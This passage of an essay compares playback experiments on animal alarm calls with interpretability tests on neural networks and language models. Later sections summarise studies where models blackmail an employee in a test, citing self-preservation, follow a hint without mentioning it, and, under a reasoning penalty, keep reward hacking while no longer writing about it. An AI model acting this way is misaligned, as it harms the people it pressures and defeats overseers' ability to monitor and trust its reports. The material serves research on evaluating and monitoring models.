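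The experiment also used few recordings. No group heard the same pair twice, so the groups were independent, but the alarm calls came from only four Campbell's males. A peculiar alarm recording might therefore explain the results, though a peculiar predator recording can't, because the same shrieks and growls followed both kinds of prime.

A more basic problem is that the primes also made the Diana monkeys call. After a Campbell's eagle alarm, the females gave their own eagle alarms, so the groups in the first row had already given that call five minutes before they heard the eagle. Monkeys that avoid repeating an alarm so soon would produce the same pattern without thinking of an eagle.

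Groups that stay silent after hearing a prime could help separate the two explanations. Some Diana monkeys respond to chimpanzee alarm calls by hiding quietly, probably because chimpanzees hunt them. Zuberbühler (2000) played leopard growls five minutes after such calls, and the results fitted the idea that the quiet monkeys had not understood that the chimpanzees were warning of a leopard. But these monkeys had not given leopard alarms either, so both explanations predict that they would respond to the growls. A decisive test would need a group that understands the prime but stays silent. If that group then responded weakly to the predator, its own earlier calls could not be the reason.

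### Grunts that change the response to a later scream

Some signals cause no visible reaction at first. Dominant female baboons in Botswana often grunt at lower-ranking females, who usually do nothing obvious in return. Cheney and Seyfarth tested whether a grunt after a fight changes how the loser later responds to the winner. After a dominant female threatened a subordinate, they noted whether she grunted to the subordinate within ten minutes, and then played the subordinate a recording of the dominant female's scream. A higher-ranking female's scream can signal danger to the listener, because females who are attacked often threaten somebody weaker.

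In 15 pairs of females, the subordinate looked towards the loudspeaker for less time if the dominant female had grunted after the fight. She then responded much as she did when the two had not interacted for at least 90 minutes. An approach without a grunt did not have this effect, although there were only five such cases.

The scream was a playback but the grunts were natural, so females that grunted may also have been friendlier in ways the observers missed. Even if the grunts caused the effect, Cheney and Seyfarth see two explanations. The dominant female may want to reassure her opponent, or the subordinate may just have learned that an attack rarely follows a grunt.

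### A stick that moves like a snake

Japanese tits, small woodland birds, give a "jar" call to snakes and a "chicka" call to a wider range of predators, such as crows and martens. Most adults look down at the ground after a jar call and scan horizontally after a chicka call. In 2018 Toshitaka Suzuki tested whether the jar call also prepares them to see a snake. He played calls to tits while using a string to move a stick like a snake along the ground or a tree trunk.

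The tits approached the stick when they heard jar calls, but not when they heard chicka calls or the calls that tits use to gather a flock. They also did not approach when the stick just swung from a bush, even with jar calls playing. Suzuki concluded that the jar call evokes a search image, a mental picture of what to look for. *Conspecific alarm calls, but not food-associated calls*, a 2025 study of a bonobo, notes that coal tits respond similarly when they hear the Japanese tits' calls.

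Bond (2018), in *Searching images and the meaning of alarm calls*, argues that a chain of innate responses could produce the same result without the bird needing a mental picture of a snake. The call makes the bird look down, looking down makes it more likely to notice the stick, and the stick's winding movement triggers an approach.

The trials with sticks on tree trunks partly answer this objection. A bird that scans horizontally after a chicka call should notice a stick on a trunk at least as easily as one that looks down, but it didn't approach. The jar call therefore seems to affect how tits treat snake-like objects, not just where they look. General fear doesn't easily explain this either, because the other alarm call did not have the same effect. But the experiment can't show how detailed the supposed mental picture is. The jar call might only make tits more willing to approach anything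 long that winds.

Bond proposes a more detailed test with a realistic toy snake. Each bird would encounter, at different times, the snake alone, the snake with a jar call, an object that doesn't match the call, and a jar call alone. If the call evokes a search image, tits should find the snake faster after hearing it, and should still respond when the toy lacks a feature such as the right colour. Suzuki objects that a mental image is information the bird retrieves without seeing the real thing, so the best test object is one that tits would ignore without the call. Both designs would be useful, because a crude stick shows that the call adds something, and a toy snake whose features researchers can change one by one could show what it adds.

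### The dispute over functional reference

Joseph Macedonia and Christopher Evans proposed the term "functional reference" in 1993 for calls that work as if the caller were referring to something, whatever the caller intends. They required such a call to meet the two conditions given earlier, a specific context and a suitable response, and also to be acoustically distinct.

Many calls turned out to fail this standard. *Monkey Alarm Calling* (Fichtel, 2020) lists several primates whose supposed predator alarms also occur in other situations. Male Diana monkeys, for example, respond to falling trees with calls that overlap with their eagle alarms.

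In 2012 Brandon Wheeler and Julia Fischer recommended abandoning the concept of functional reference. Fischer (2016), in *Primate vocal production and the riddle of language evolution*, summarises their argument. Every signal must predict something, because otherwise receivers would evolve to ignore it. Calls that meet the definition therefore differ from other signals only in degree, and finding them reveals little about how human words came to refer to things. Fischer thinks calls resemble language in how listeners interpret them. It doesn't matter to a listener whether a call expresses an emotion or names a predator, as long as it helps to predict events.

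In 2015, Andrea Scarantino and Zanna Clay defended a broader version of functional reference, in which a signal can refer even if its use varies with context. The earlier calculation with vervet calls shows why this is reasonable. A call that sounded like an eagle alarm had only about a 30% chance of coming from an eagle encounter, but if a listener could rule out a nearby fight, the chance would rise to almost 100%. In that context, the call is very informative about eagles, although it isn't specific to them.

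Rendall replies that a baby's cry would also qualify. The cry expresses distress, but a parent who knows when the baby last ate and slept can often infer what is wrong. If the term covers crying, it no longer picks out anything resembling language. Rendall holds that words refer because speakers intend to inform somebody, and monkeys show little sign of this intention. Macaque mothers, for example, failed to warn their infants of a danger that did not threaten the mothers.

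Michael Owren and Rendall have also questioned whether calls carry information at all. They see a call as a way of influencing the listener. An abrupt, harsh sound can startle an animal directly, and other sounds gain an emotional effect through experience. An experiment that Zuberbühler describes supports this view. Captive ring-tailed lemurs looked up at the sky when researchers played them the raptor alarms of sifakas, another lemur species, although they had never heard those calls. They can't have learned what the calls meant, so they were probably responding to acoustic features that their own alarms share.

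Other results show that the sound alone doesn't determine how receivers respond. Fichtel describes two populations of Coquerel's sifakas that give the same general alarm call in the same situations. Wild sifakas, which face predators from the air and the ground, looked down and climbed up when they heard it. Semi-captive sifakas, which face predators only from the air, looked up and climbed down. The difference must therefore come from the listeners, most likely from what they had learned.

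Owren and Rendall can accept this, since they allow for learned emotional responses. But to explain the Diana monkeys this way, they would need one learned state for eagles and another for leopards, and calls from two species and the predator's own voice would all have to be able to trigger each state. Such a state would serve much of the function that others attribute to a representation of the predator. A simpler explanation, which the evidence does not rule out, is that the monkeys avoid repeating a recent alarm.

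Some of the disagreement is about whether callers or listeners matter more. Seyfarth and Cheney, in *Signalers and Receivers in Animal Communication* (2003), argue that a signal can easily be both emotional and referential. A frightened monkey may call without meaning to inform anyone, but its neighbours may still learn from the call which predator is near. The playback results support this view of listeners better than any claim about what callers intend.

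### Concepts and associated words in a language model

Steering results are open to similar readings. A direction labeled "France" may represent the country, or it may only make words such as "Paris" more likely. Everything a language model does ends in probabilities for the next token, just as everything a vervet does ends in muscle movements, so this fact can't settle which reading is right. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call trying to settle the question this way the "Re-description Fallacy", because describing what a model does as next-token prediction leaves open how it arrives at its predictions.

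To separate the two readings, researchers can ask questions whose answers have no particular association with the label. For example, they could insert a France activation from a middle layer while the model answers questions about Germany.

| Question about Germany | Usual answer | If the model uses the content "France" | If the activation only promotes French words |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is its capital? | Berlin | Paris | Paris |
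| Does it have a Mediterranean coast? | No | Yes | No |
| Does it border Poland? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it border Belgium? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Researchers usually ask about the capital, but that question can't distinguish the hypotheses. The next two questions can, because the word "yes" is no more associated with France than "no" is. Their answers also have to change in opposite directions, so an activation that only makes the model agree more often would fail one of them. The question about Belgium checks that the patch doesn't just reverse every answer. If the model passes all four, it has combined the inserted content with other knowledge. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have worked out the answer for Germany before the layer where the researchers intervened.

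The questions should be unfamiliar, because a model may have memorised common ones. Millière and Buckner describe a 2023 study in which GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on stories that test whether someone understands another person's false belief. In another study, small changes to such stories sharply reduced its accuracy, even though the stories still required the same reasoning. GPT-3 is out of date, but the same check works on any model.

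Following the animal designs, researchers can also test whether activations with the same content are interchangeable, like the wrr and the chutter. A network does not habituate from one run to the next, so they would compare the activations' effects instead. They could take one activation from a prompt about France and another from a prompt about "the country with the Eiffel Tower", then see whether both have the same effect on the four answers. An activation from a prompt about the novelist Anatole France should not have that effect, even though the word is the same.

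Ambiguous words allow a test similar to Suzuki's stick experiment. Researchers could insert an activation labeled "finance" while a model reads "Anna sat down by the bank", then ask the model whether Anna is near water. If the activation represents finance, it should make "no" more likely. It should make little difference if the sentence says "river" instead of "bank", just as the jar call made no difference to how the birds responded to the swinging stick.

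### Use and misrepresentation

Many philosophers think that an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the information. Probes can test the first condition, and interventions can test the second. Many also require that the state can be wrong. A vervet that climbs a tree during a playback of an alarm call is acting as if there were a leopard when there isn't one, so if the call means "leopard", the experimenter has deceived the monkey.

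Researchers can look for natural mistakes in networks as well as create artificial ones. For example, a model should continue "The key to the cabinets" with "is", but it might write "are" while a direction labeled "plural subject" is active. The model may have misrepresented the subject as plural and acted on the mistake. Alternatively, the label may be wrong, and the direction may correctly represent that the nearest noun is plural.

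One sentence can't show whether the direction misrepresented the subject or was mislabeled. If the direction follows the subject in most sentences, including "The keys to the cabinet", and the model relies on it to choose the verb, the mistake is probably a misrepresentation. If it follows the nearest noun whenever the two differ, the label needs changing.

The same difficulty affects animal calls. A chutter during a fight might be a false snake alarm or a correct use of a call with a broader meaning. Vervets chutter in so many fights that the broader meaning is more plausible. But without an independent reason to prefer one meaning, a researcher can always broaden the label until no use of the signal counts as a mistake, and then the label can no longer be wrong.

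### Several interpretations that pass the same test

Even a successful intervention can support more than one account of what a network computes. Suppose a network receives two pairs of items and answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One hypothesis is that a late activation records separately whether each pair matches, and another is that it records only how many pairs match. If researchers replace the whole activation with one from another run, both hypotheses predict the answer from that run, so a perfect score supports them equally. To tell the hypotheses apart, the researchers would have to change only the information about one pair.

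Sutter and colleagues, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, used a task of this kind to study how the problem grows when researchers allow more complicated ways of reading an activation. The search works like the earlier one for a direction, except that it first applies a reversible transformation $\phi$ to the baseline and source activations, $h_b$ and $h_s$. The patched activation is

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(S(\phi(h_b),\, \phi(h_s))\big)$$

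where $S$ replaces chosen entries of the transformed baseline with the corresponding entries from the source. If $\phi$ only rotates the activations, this amounts to patching along straight directions. If $\phi$ is itself a neural network, it can pick out curved and tangled patterns.

The team compared a small trained network with different procedures for the task. One procedure worked out both comparisons before combining them, and another worked out only the left one, then did the rest in a single step. With straight directions, both fitted the early layers well but the third layer much worse, which suggested where the network held the comparisons. With a flexible $\phi$, both fitted almost perfectly in every layer, so the fit no longer suggested a location. The most flexible version scored over 80% even on networks with random weights.

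Sutter and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, for any procedure for a task and any network that solves it, some transformation will match the two. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations, which lets a complicated enough transformation identify exactly which inputs are involved and supply whatever activation leads to the required answer. They describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, and the proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a transformation from limited data. But in their experiments, transformations learned from examples scored well on new ones, so testing on new examples of the same task is not a sufficient safeguard.

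One procedure that began by copying the first item failed, scoring about 50% with every kind of transformation, no better than guessing on a yes-or-no task. Sutter and colleagues think their transformation was not powerful enough in this case, since the network did seem to store the item. If so, the procedure failed the test because of a limit in the search rather than anything in the network.

Results on language models offer some support for simpler transformations. A model with 410 million parameters began to succeed at the task with Mary and John only after about 3,000 training steps. A flexible transformation fitted the proposed procedure almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. The fit with straight directions improved roughly in step with the model's accuracy and became nearly perfect only at the end. Straight directions are therefore more informative, because they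 give a worse score when the model can't do the task.

Researchers disagree about how much they lose by considering only straight directions. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small networks that learned to repeat sequences using clearly non-linear "onion" representations, but reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable this way. The disagreement is partly about what counts as non-linear. A model might represent the days of the week as points on a circle. The circle is curved, but it lies in a flat plane, so a researcher can patch the whole plane without a curved transformation.

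Searching for straight directions and flat planes is therefore a sensible place to start, but it assumes that the network stores information in those forms. A search that fails may have missed a variable stored in another form. If only a more flexible search succeeds, researchers need evidence that the variable was in the network and was not created by the search itself.

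## Testing messages between AI agents and written reasoning

Messages and written reasoning resemble animal calls more than activations do. An experimenter can read them directly and, because they reach the receiver through its normal input, can replace them without changing the receiver's internals. But as the bee dispute showed, a pattern that an observer can read may not affect the receiver.

### Messages that the receiver ignores

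Some AI agents learn their own code for communicating with each other. Researchers give untrained agents a task and a channel for sending arbitrary symbols, then reward them for doing the task well. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) found that most measures of such codes covered only the sender. They distinguished positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, from positive listening, where the messages an agent receives change its behaviour.

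Suppose two agents can both see a lamp, which is red in half the rounds and green in the rest. The sender sends X in 90% of red rounds and Y in 90% of green ones. The mutual information between the colour $c$ and the message $m$ is

$$I = \sum_{c,m} p(c,m)\log_2\frac{p(c,m)}{p(c)\,p(m)} = 0.9\log_2\frac{0.45}{0.25} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.05}{0.25} \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

A value of 0 would mean that the message reveals nothing about the lamp, and 1 that it always identifies the colour. The sender therefore shows positive signalling. There are two possible receivers, each of which can go left or right. Receiver A goes left when the lamp is red, whatever the message, while receiver B goes left when the message is X, whatever the lamp shows.

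| Situation | Receiver A goes left | Receiver B goes left |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rounds with message X | 90% | 100% |
| Ordinary rounds with message Y | 10% | 0% |
| Red lamp, experimenter delivers X | 100% | 100% |
| Red lamp, experimenter delivers Y | 100% | 0% |

In ordinary rounds, both receivers seem to follow the message. Only the last two rows show that A ignores it.

The agents that Lowe and colleagues trained behaved much like A. In each round, two agents saw a new table of payoffs, exchanged symbols and then acted at the same time. With two possible actions, an agent's messages predicted its own next action with a score of 0.202, where 0 means no relationship. The team then trained agents while replacing every message with a random symbol before delivery. The original messages could not have influenced anyone, yet the score was 0.198. In the ordinary version, changing a message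 had almost no effect on the other agent's action in 89% of games with two actions and 99.9% of games with eight.

The signalling was a by-product of the agents' design. The same layers fed both the action and the message, and those layers separated situations by the best action, so the messages differed too. When the team used separate networks for actions and messages, the score fell to 0.028. The receivers also had little to gain from the messages, since the payoffs alone predicted the other agent's action about as well as the payoffs and message together. Lowe and colleagues did not claim that this failure is common.

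Correlations can also miss real listening. Suppose a sender always announces its next action truthfully, but the receiver's best reply to each message depends on the payoffs. Over many random payoff tables, each message will lead to each reply about equally often, so messages and replies will look unrelated. To detect the listening, researchers have to change the message while keeping the payoffs the same.

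Swapping one real message for another is a safer test than deleting it. Lowe and colleagues warn that a network may fail on a blank message just because the input is unusual, even if the original message contained nothing useful.

*Emergent Language* (2024), a survey, defines listening more broadly, so that an agent that processes a message and then rejects it has still listened. A swap experiment that measures only actions would miss this kind of listening.

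### Replacing a message while holding the situation fixed

Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, built a game to test whether a learned symbol affects the agent that receives it. The sender sees a private label, and the receiver must identify it from the message alone. In a matched-support intervention, the experimenter replaces the message with a shuffled one that could plausibly occur in that situation, while keeping the receiver's state and task the same. The experimenter then measures how much the probability of the receiver's action changes.

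Liu accepts a causal claim only after six checks, in this order:

1. Diversity: the sender uses different messages.
2. Positive control: the test detects an effect where there should be one.
3. Necessity: the receiver does worse without the message.
4. Generalisation: the result holds on new cases.
5. Causality: replacing the message changes the action.
6. Channel exclusivity: the receiver can't get the information another way.

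Over six runs of 100,000 decisions each, the receiver was right 99.9% of the time with the true message, 50.3% with a shuffled one and 50.0% with none. Replacing the message changed the probability of the action by 0.998 on average.

These results are not very surprising, because a receiver that has only the message to go on can succeed only by using it. The experiment is most useful for showing that the test works when the answer is known. Liu makes a similarly modest claim for it, and says the result does not show that the symbols have a meaning humans could interpret, that they combine like words, or that other agents' messages have similar effects.

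The failed versions are at least as instructive. In the first game, both agents could earn the most by always taking the same action, so they never needed to communicate. In another, the receiver could still get the private information from an image, although the control was supposed to hide it. The final game also seemed to fail at first, when the agents had received only 79 training updates. Accuracy was 50%, and replacing the message changed the action probability by only 0.0009, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. After 12,500 updates, the effect was almost as large as it could be.

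Liu also discarded a mutual-information score of 1 bit, the maximum, because the agents had used so many rare message sequences that the estimate was meaningless. If every message occurs only once, each one "predicts" the action perfectly in the sample, even if the messages are random.

Agents built on language models are harder to test because they usually have information besides the message. To find out whether a coding agent responds to the content of test reports or only to their format, an experimenter could deliver these messages when every test has passed:

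| Message | If the coding agent uses the content | If it responds only to the format |
|---|---|---|
| "Login test: failed" | Inspects the login code | Looks for a fault |
| "Payment test: failed" | Inspects the payment code | Looks for a fault |
| "Login test: passed" | Carries on | Looks for a fault |
| The login failure described in a casual sentence | Inspects the login code | Carries on |

Sending the first message under another agent's name would show whether the sender matters. The experimenter should also record whether the coding agent reruns the tests before it changes anything. An agent that checks the report and finds it false has responded to the message, even if it leaves the code unchanged.

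### Signals that affect the sender

All these tests check for an effect on the receiver, but a signal can also affect the sender. In *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents*, Nunley (2026) simulated pairs of agents that had to reach the right kind of cover before a predator attacked. Only one agent in each pair received a warning about which cover was safe. Both agents could call, and each heard its own calls as well as its partner's.

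More than 2,000 runs of simulated evolution produced 112 agents with perfect survival scores. Most used one of three strategies. Safety callers (39%) called once they had reached safe cover. Alarm indicators (22%) and self-regulatory callers (20%) both called during a threat, but only the self-regulatory callers needed to hear their own calls to keep escaping. The table shows average survival scores when Nunley blocked part of what the agents heard. Every score was 1 when nothing was blocked.

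| Strategy | Own calls blocked | Partner's calls blocked | Both blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety callers | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Alarm indicators | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Self-regulatory callers | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.23 |

A researcher who blocked all calls would see the self-regulatory callers' score fall to 0.23 and might attribute the whole loss to the partner's lack of information. Blocking each path separately shows that much of the loss occurs because the caller no longer hears itself. Playing calls only to the partner would not reveal this effect.

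There are three reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. Nunley had already defined the self-regulatory group by its dependence on self-hearing, though in a separate test on single agents. The agents also heard both sets of calls through a single summed input, so blocking one set gave the network an unusual signal as well as less information. With only five neurons inside each network, an agent may also have used its own call as a memory that a larger network wouldn't need. Nunley connects the result to the dispute over influence and meaning, because the call influences the caller.

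### Truncating and altering written reasoning

When a language model writes a chain of thought, the written reasoning that comes before its answer, it always receives its own signal. This text may guide the answer, or the answer may already be fixed before the model starts writing.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They altered its reasoning in four ways.

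- They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the answer was already the final one, the model may not have needed the rest.
- They put a mistake in one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They replaced the reasoning with dots, to check whether the model benefits just from having more text, and so more computation, before it answers.
- They paraphrased the reasoning, to check whether the exact wording carried hidden information.

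The table gives results for four of the eight sets. The two effect scores summarise how often the answer changed, and 0 means it never did.

| Questions | Effect of truncation | Effect of mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exams in many subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
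| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. On the easy science questions, the model was right 96% of the time without reasoning, so it had little to gain. Accuracy is a poor measure of whether reasoning affects the answer, as the logic questions show. Reasoning changed many of those answers but hardly improved accuracy, presumably because it made about as many right answers wrong as it corrected.

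Replacing the written reasoning with dots did not improve accuracy, and paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original. Lanham and colleagues treat each test as ruling out one way reasoning can mislead, not as proof that the reasoning accurately describes how the model reached its answer. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their reasoning.

If a model's answer stays the same after researchers insert a mistake into its reasoning, the model may not have used the inserted sentence, or it may have corrected the mistake. Researchers can look for a correction in the text that follows. They can also insert a correct step written by another model, one of the interventions in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026). If this changes the answer as often as a mistake does, the model is probably reacting to text it didn't write rather than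 to the mistake.

Replacing all the reasoning avoids the problem of partial corrections but loses detail. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole text with a single ellipsis and scores the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. It applies this test to answers where the model followed a hint without mentioning it. Reasoning can leave out something important and still help determine the answer, so this test can disagree with one that checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

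### Resampling a step

The reasoning Lanham and colleagues studied averaged only four sentences. Longer reasoning often repeats itself, and *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step hardly ever had a meaningful effect. The models could usually recover the answer from other steps. As with redundant components in patching, the lack of an effect does not show that the step was unimportant.

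Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, dealt with this by removing an idea repeatedly. They delete a sentence and let the model write on from that point many times. If the idea comes back later, they remove it again. They then compare the outcomes of runs in which the idea never returns with those of runs that contain the original sentence. With $p'(a)$ and $p(a)$ as the shares of outcome $a$ in the two sets, the effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

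$$D = \sum_a p'(a)\ln\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}$$

which is 0 if the shares are identical. If there were only two outcomes, a change from 50% to 53% would give about 0.002.

The team applied the method to a test in which models can blackmail an employee over an affair. They took 20 examples of reasoning that led to blackmail from each of four models, and resampled 100 times from each sentence. Some sentences gave self-preservation as a reason, such as the claim that the model's survival outweighs ethical concerns. These were the easiest to remove, and removing them had an effect of only about 0.001 to 0.003. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

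Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival are probably rationalisations. That is a reasonable conclusion about the statements, but it doesn't rule out that something like self-preservation influenced the models. It could act through the plans themselves, or through activations that never produce a sentence about survival.

The source of an inserted sentence also matters. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern changed rates of blackmail little. Sentences from other models, or from the same model in another context, also had small effects. When the team resampled until the model itself wrote a sentence with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and in some cases blackmail stopped completely.

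The difference is smaller in the text right after the insertion. In the blackmail test, the model's plan shifted after 65% of handwritten sentences and 67% of resampled ones. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect 25% of the time, compared with 11% for resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that models often ignore or soon overwrite text that doesn't fit. Resampled sentences may also be more specific to the situation, so their advantage may not come only from sounding natural. Either way, a weak response to a handwritten sentence is poor evidence that its idea doesn't matter. Researchers can also edit the model's internal state instead of the text. In *VERS* (2026), one such edit raised the share of next paragraphs that began with doubt from 8.8% to 35.1%, compared with 6.5% for a random vector.

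### Playing reasoning back without the hint

Another experiment by Macar and colleagues comes close to a true playback. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least ten percentage points more common. For each, they picked one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

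They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first sentence of this reasoning, and let it finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then three, and so on. The model therefore received the signal, the biased reasoning, without the hint that usually causes it.

The model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of the reasoning, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The text therefore carried the hint's influence without mentioning the hint, which Macar and colleagues call nudged reasoning. The hint seems to affect many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. Across all the reasoning collected, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

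The experiment can't show how common nudged reasoning is, because the team selected questions on which the hint worked and chose the examples by hand. It also lacks a useful control. Any argument for a wrong answer might persuade the model, including one it wrote without a hint. Playing back arguments written without a hint for the same answers would show how much of the effect is specific to hinted reasoning.

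### When training separates reasoning from conduct

A signal that was informative before training may be much less so afterwards. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example involving reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. In a small training run, a penalty for such shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

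| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was taking far fewer shortcuts, when it was probably taking more. If there were 100 hacks at the start and they rose by the same 26% as the associated features, silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. That fall is much smaller than 61%, so the model may also have written less about the hacks it did mention.

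In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the penalty, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the explanation that the penalty suppressed the talk, but two runs can't show how much the result would vary from run to run.

Truncating or resampling the reasoning might not have revealed the problem, because these tests measure how the written text affects the answer, and here the text omitted the important fact. Google could detect the change because it also examined the solutions. Researchers who want to use written reasoning to monitor a model therefore need to check the reasoning against the model's actions, and repeat the check after any training that could reward or penalise the reasoning.

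## Standards for interpretability claims and the limits of the comparison

Suppose a researcher adds a "France" vector to a model's activations and the model starts writing about Paris. The experiment supports the claim that this vector changed this output, but not the stronger claim that the model uses this vector to represent France. Several other claims fall between these two in strength.

### Six claims and the tests they need

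| Claim | Test it needs | Usual way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The signal correlates with X | Record how often the signal occurs with and without X, at realistic base rates | The comparison leaves out similar situations, such as fights in the case of an "eagle alarm" |
| This stimulus has an effect | Present it without its usual cause, alongside a sham and a control stimulus | Any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect |
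| This class of stimuli has an effect | Repeat the test with many independent exemplars | Pseudoreplication |
| The effect is specific to X | Find cases where X and rival labels predict different responses | Something that accompanies X causes the response |
| The system uses the signal in normal operation | Remove or change the signal in ordinary runs, and compare its effect with that of natural inputs | The intervention triggers a response that is dormant on ordinary inputs |
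| The signal represents X | Show that the system combines the content with other knowledge and can be wrong about X | A simpler account predicts the same results |

The claims run roughly from weakest to strongest, but a stronger claim can hold when a weaker one doesn't. For example, a network may rely on a component that nobody has managed to label, and a vector that never occurs naturally may still change the output. The wording of a claim should match the test behind it, and readers can't tell from a verb such as "encodes" which claim is meant.

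Neuroscience offers another test of specificity, the double dissociation, which He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend to interpretability researchers. Suppose that ablating component A makes a model worse at naming capitals but not at making verbs agree. Naming capitals may be the more fragile task, which any damage would disrupt first. If ablating component B makes the model worse at verb agreement but not at naming capitals, that difference in fragility can't explain both results.

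The table combines lessons from animal and AI research and doesn't come from any one source. It resembles the three levels of evidence that Joshi and colleagues propose, but it divides their middle level, intervention, more finely.

### Auditing a study of introspection

In October 2025, Anthropic published *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a study of whether its Claude models can notice concepts that researchers have inserted into their activations. The study is a good case for the table because its main experiment closely resembles a playback.

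1. Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, such as "bread", and recorded the activation just before the reply. Subtracting the average activation for other words left a vector for "bread". Lindsey did this for 50 randomly chosen words.
2. In a new conversation, the prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
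3. Lindsey added the vector to the activations from just before the question until the end of the reply.
4. Another language model judged the reply. To count as a success, the reply had to be coherent, claim detection, name the right concept, and claim detection before mentioning the concept.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%.

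Success peaked when the vector was injected about two-thirds of the way through the network and at moderate strength. The model usually didn't report weak injections, and strong ones took over the reply, so that the model talked about vegetables instead of answering the question. Sometimes the vector affected the reply but the model didn't report it. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

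| Claim | Evidence in the study | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The vector correlates with its word | One prompt for each word | Partly met |
| Injecting a vector changes the model's answer | Detection in some injection trials and no control trials | Met |
| Concept vectors as a class have this effect | 50 random words and several further categories | Met for words, but with few wordings of the question |
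| The answer is specific to an injected concept | Tests with unrelated questions and random vectors | Partly met, and disputed |
| The model monitors its own states in normal operation | A test of whether it disowns words it did not choose | Suggestive |
| The model represents its own state | No direct evidence, as Lindsey acknowledges | Not met |

The 20% figure is imprecise. If it stands for 10 words out of 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%. Choosing the best layer and strength also tends to inflate a result, though probably not by much here. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on Gemma-3-27B. They chose the settings on 50 concepts and then tested 100 new ones, and the success rate fell only from 38% to 33%.

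The wording of the question matters more. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested seven prompts on two open models. Three gave moderate detection with no false alarms, but one that just asked whether the model noticed anything unusual gave more false alarms and fewer detections. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that, with one rewording, Gemma claimed to detect an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects, although nobody had injected anything. When shown an apple, for example, it might report the thought "temptation".

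### What the model may be detecting

The model might answer "yes" only because the injected vector makes it say yes to everything. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers.

The same control gave a different result in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) first measured up to 97% accuracy at detecting injections. They then asked factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At the most successful setting, the injection raised the score for "yes" over "no" by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the factual ones, so the apparent detection was entirely a bias towards "yes". The model did better on a task where this bias couldn't help, identifying which of ten sentences had received an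 injection up to 88% of the time, where chance was 10%.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used controls that were closer to the original question. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and found no false alarms in 80 control trials. But at one setting, injected vectors also led Qwen to say that it felt like it had hands in 29% of trials, and that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. Detection claims were more common than these absurd answers at the same layers, so bias alone did not explain them. At many other layers, though, the model was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

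Even if the model detects something, it may not detect which concept is present. Averaged over injection strengths, Qwen reported a detection in 54% of trials at its best layer, but it named the right concept in at most 14% of trials at any layer. Three-quarters of its specific wrong guesses were "apple". If the model could partly read the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have resembled that concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual, and that when it names the right concept, it does so because the vector pushes it to talk about that concept.

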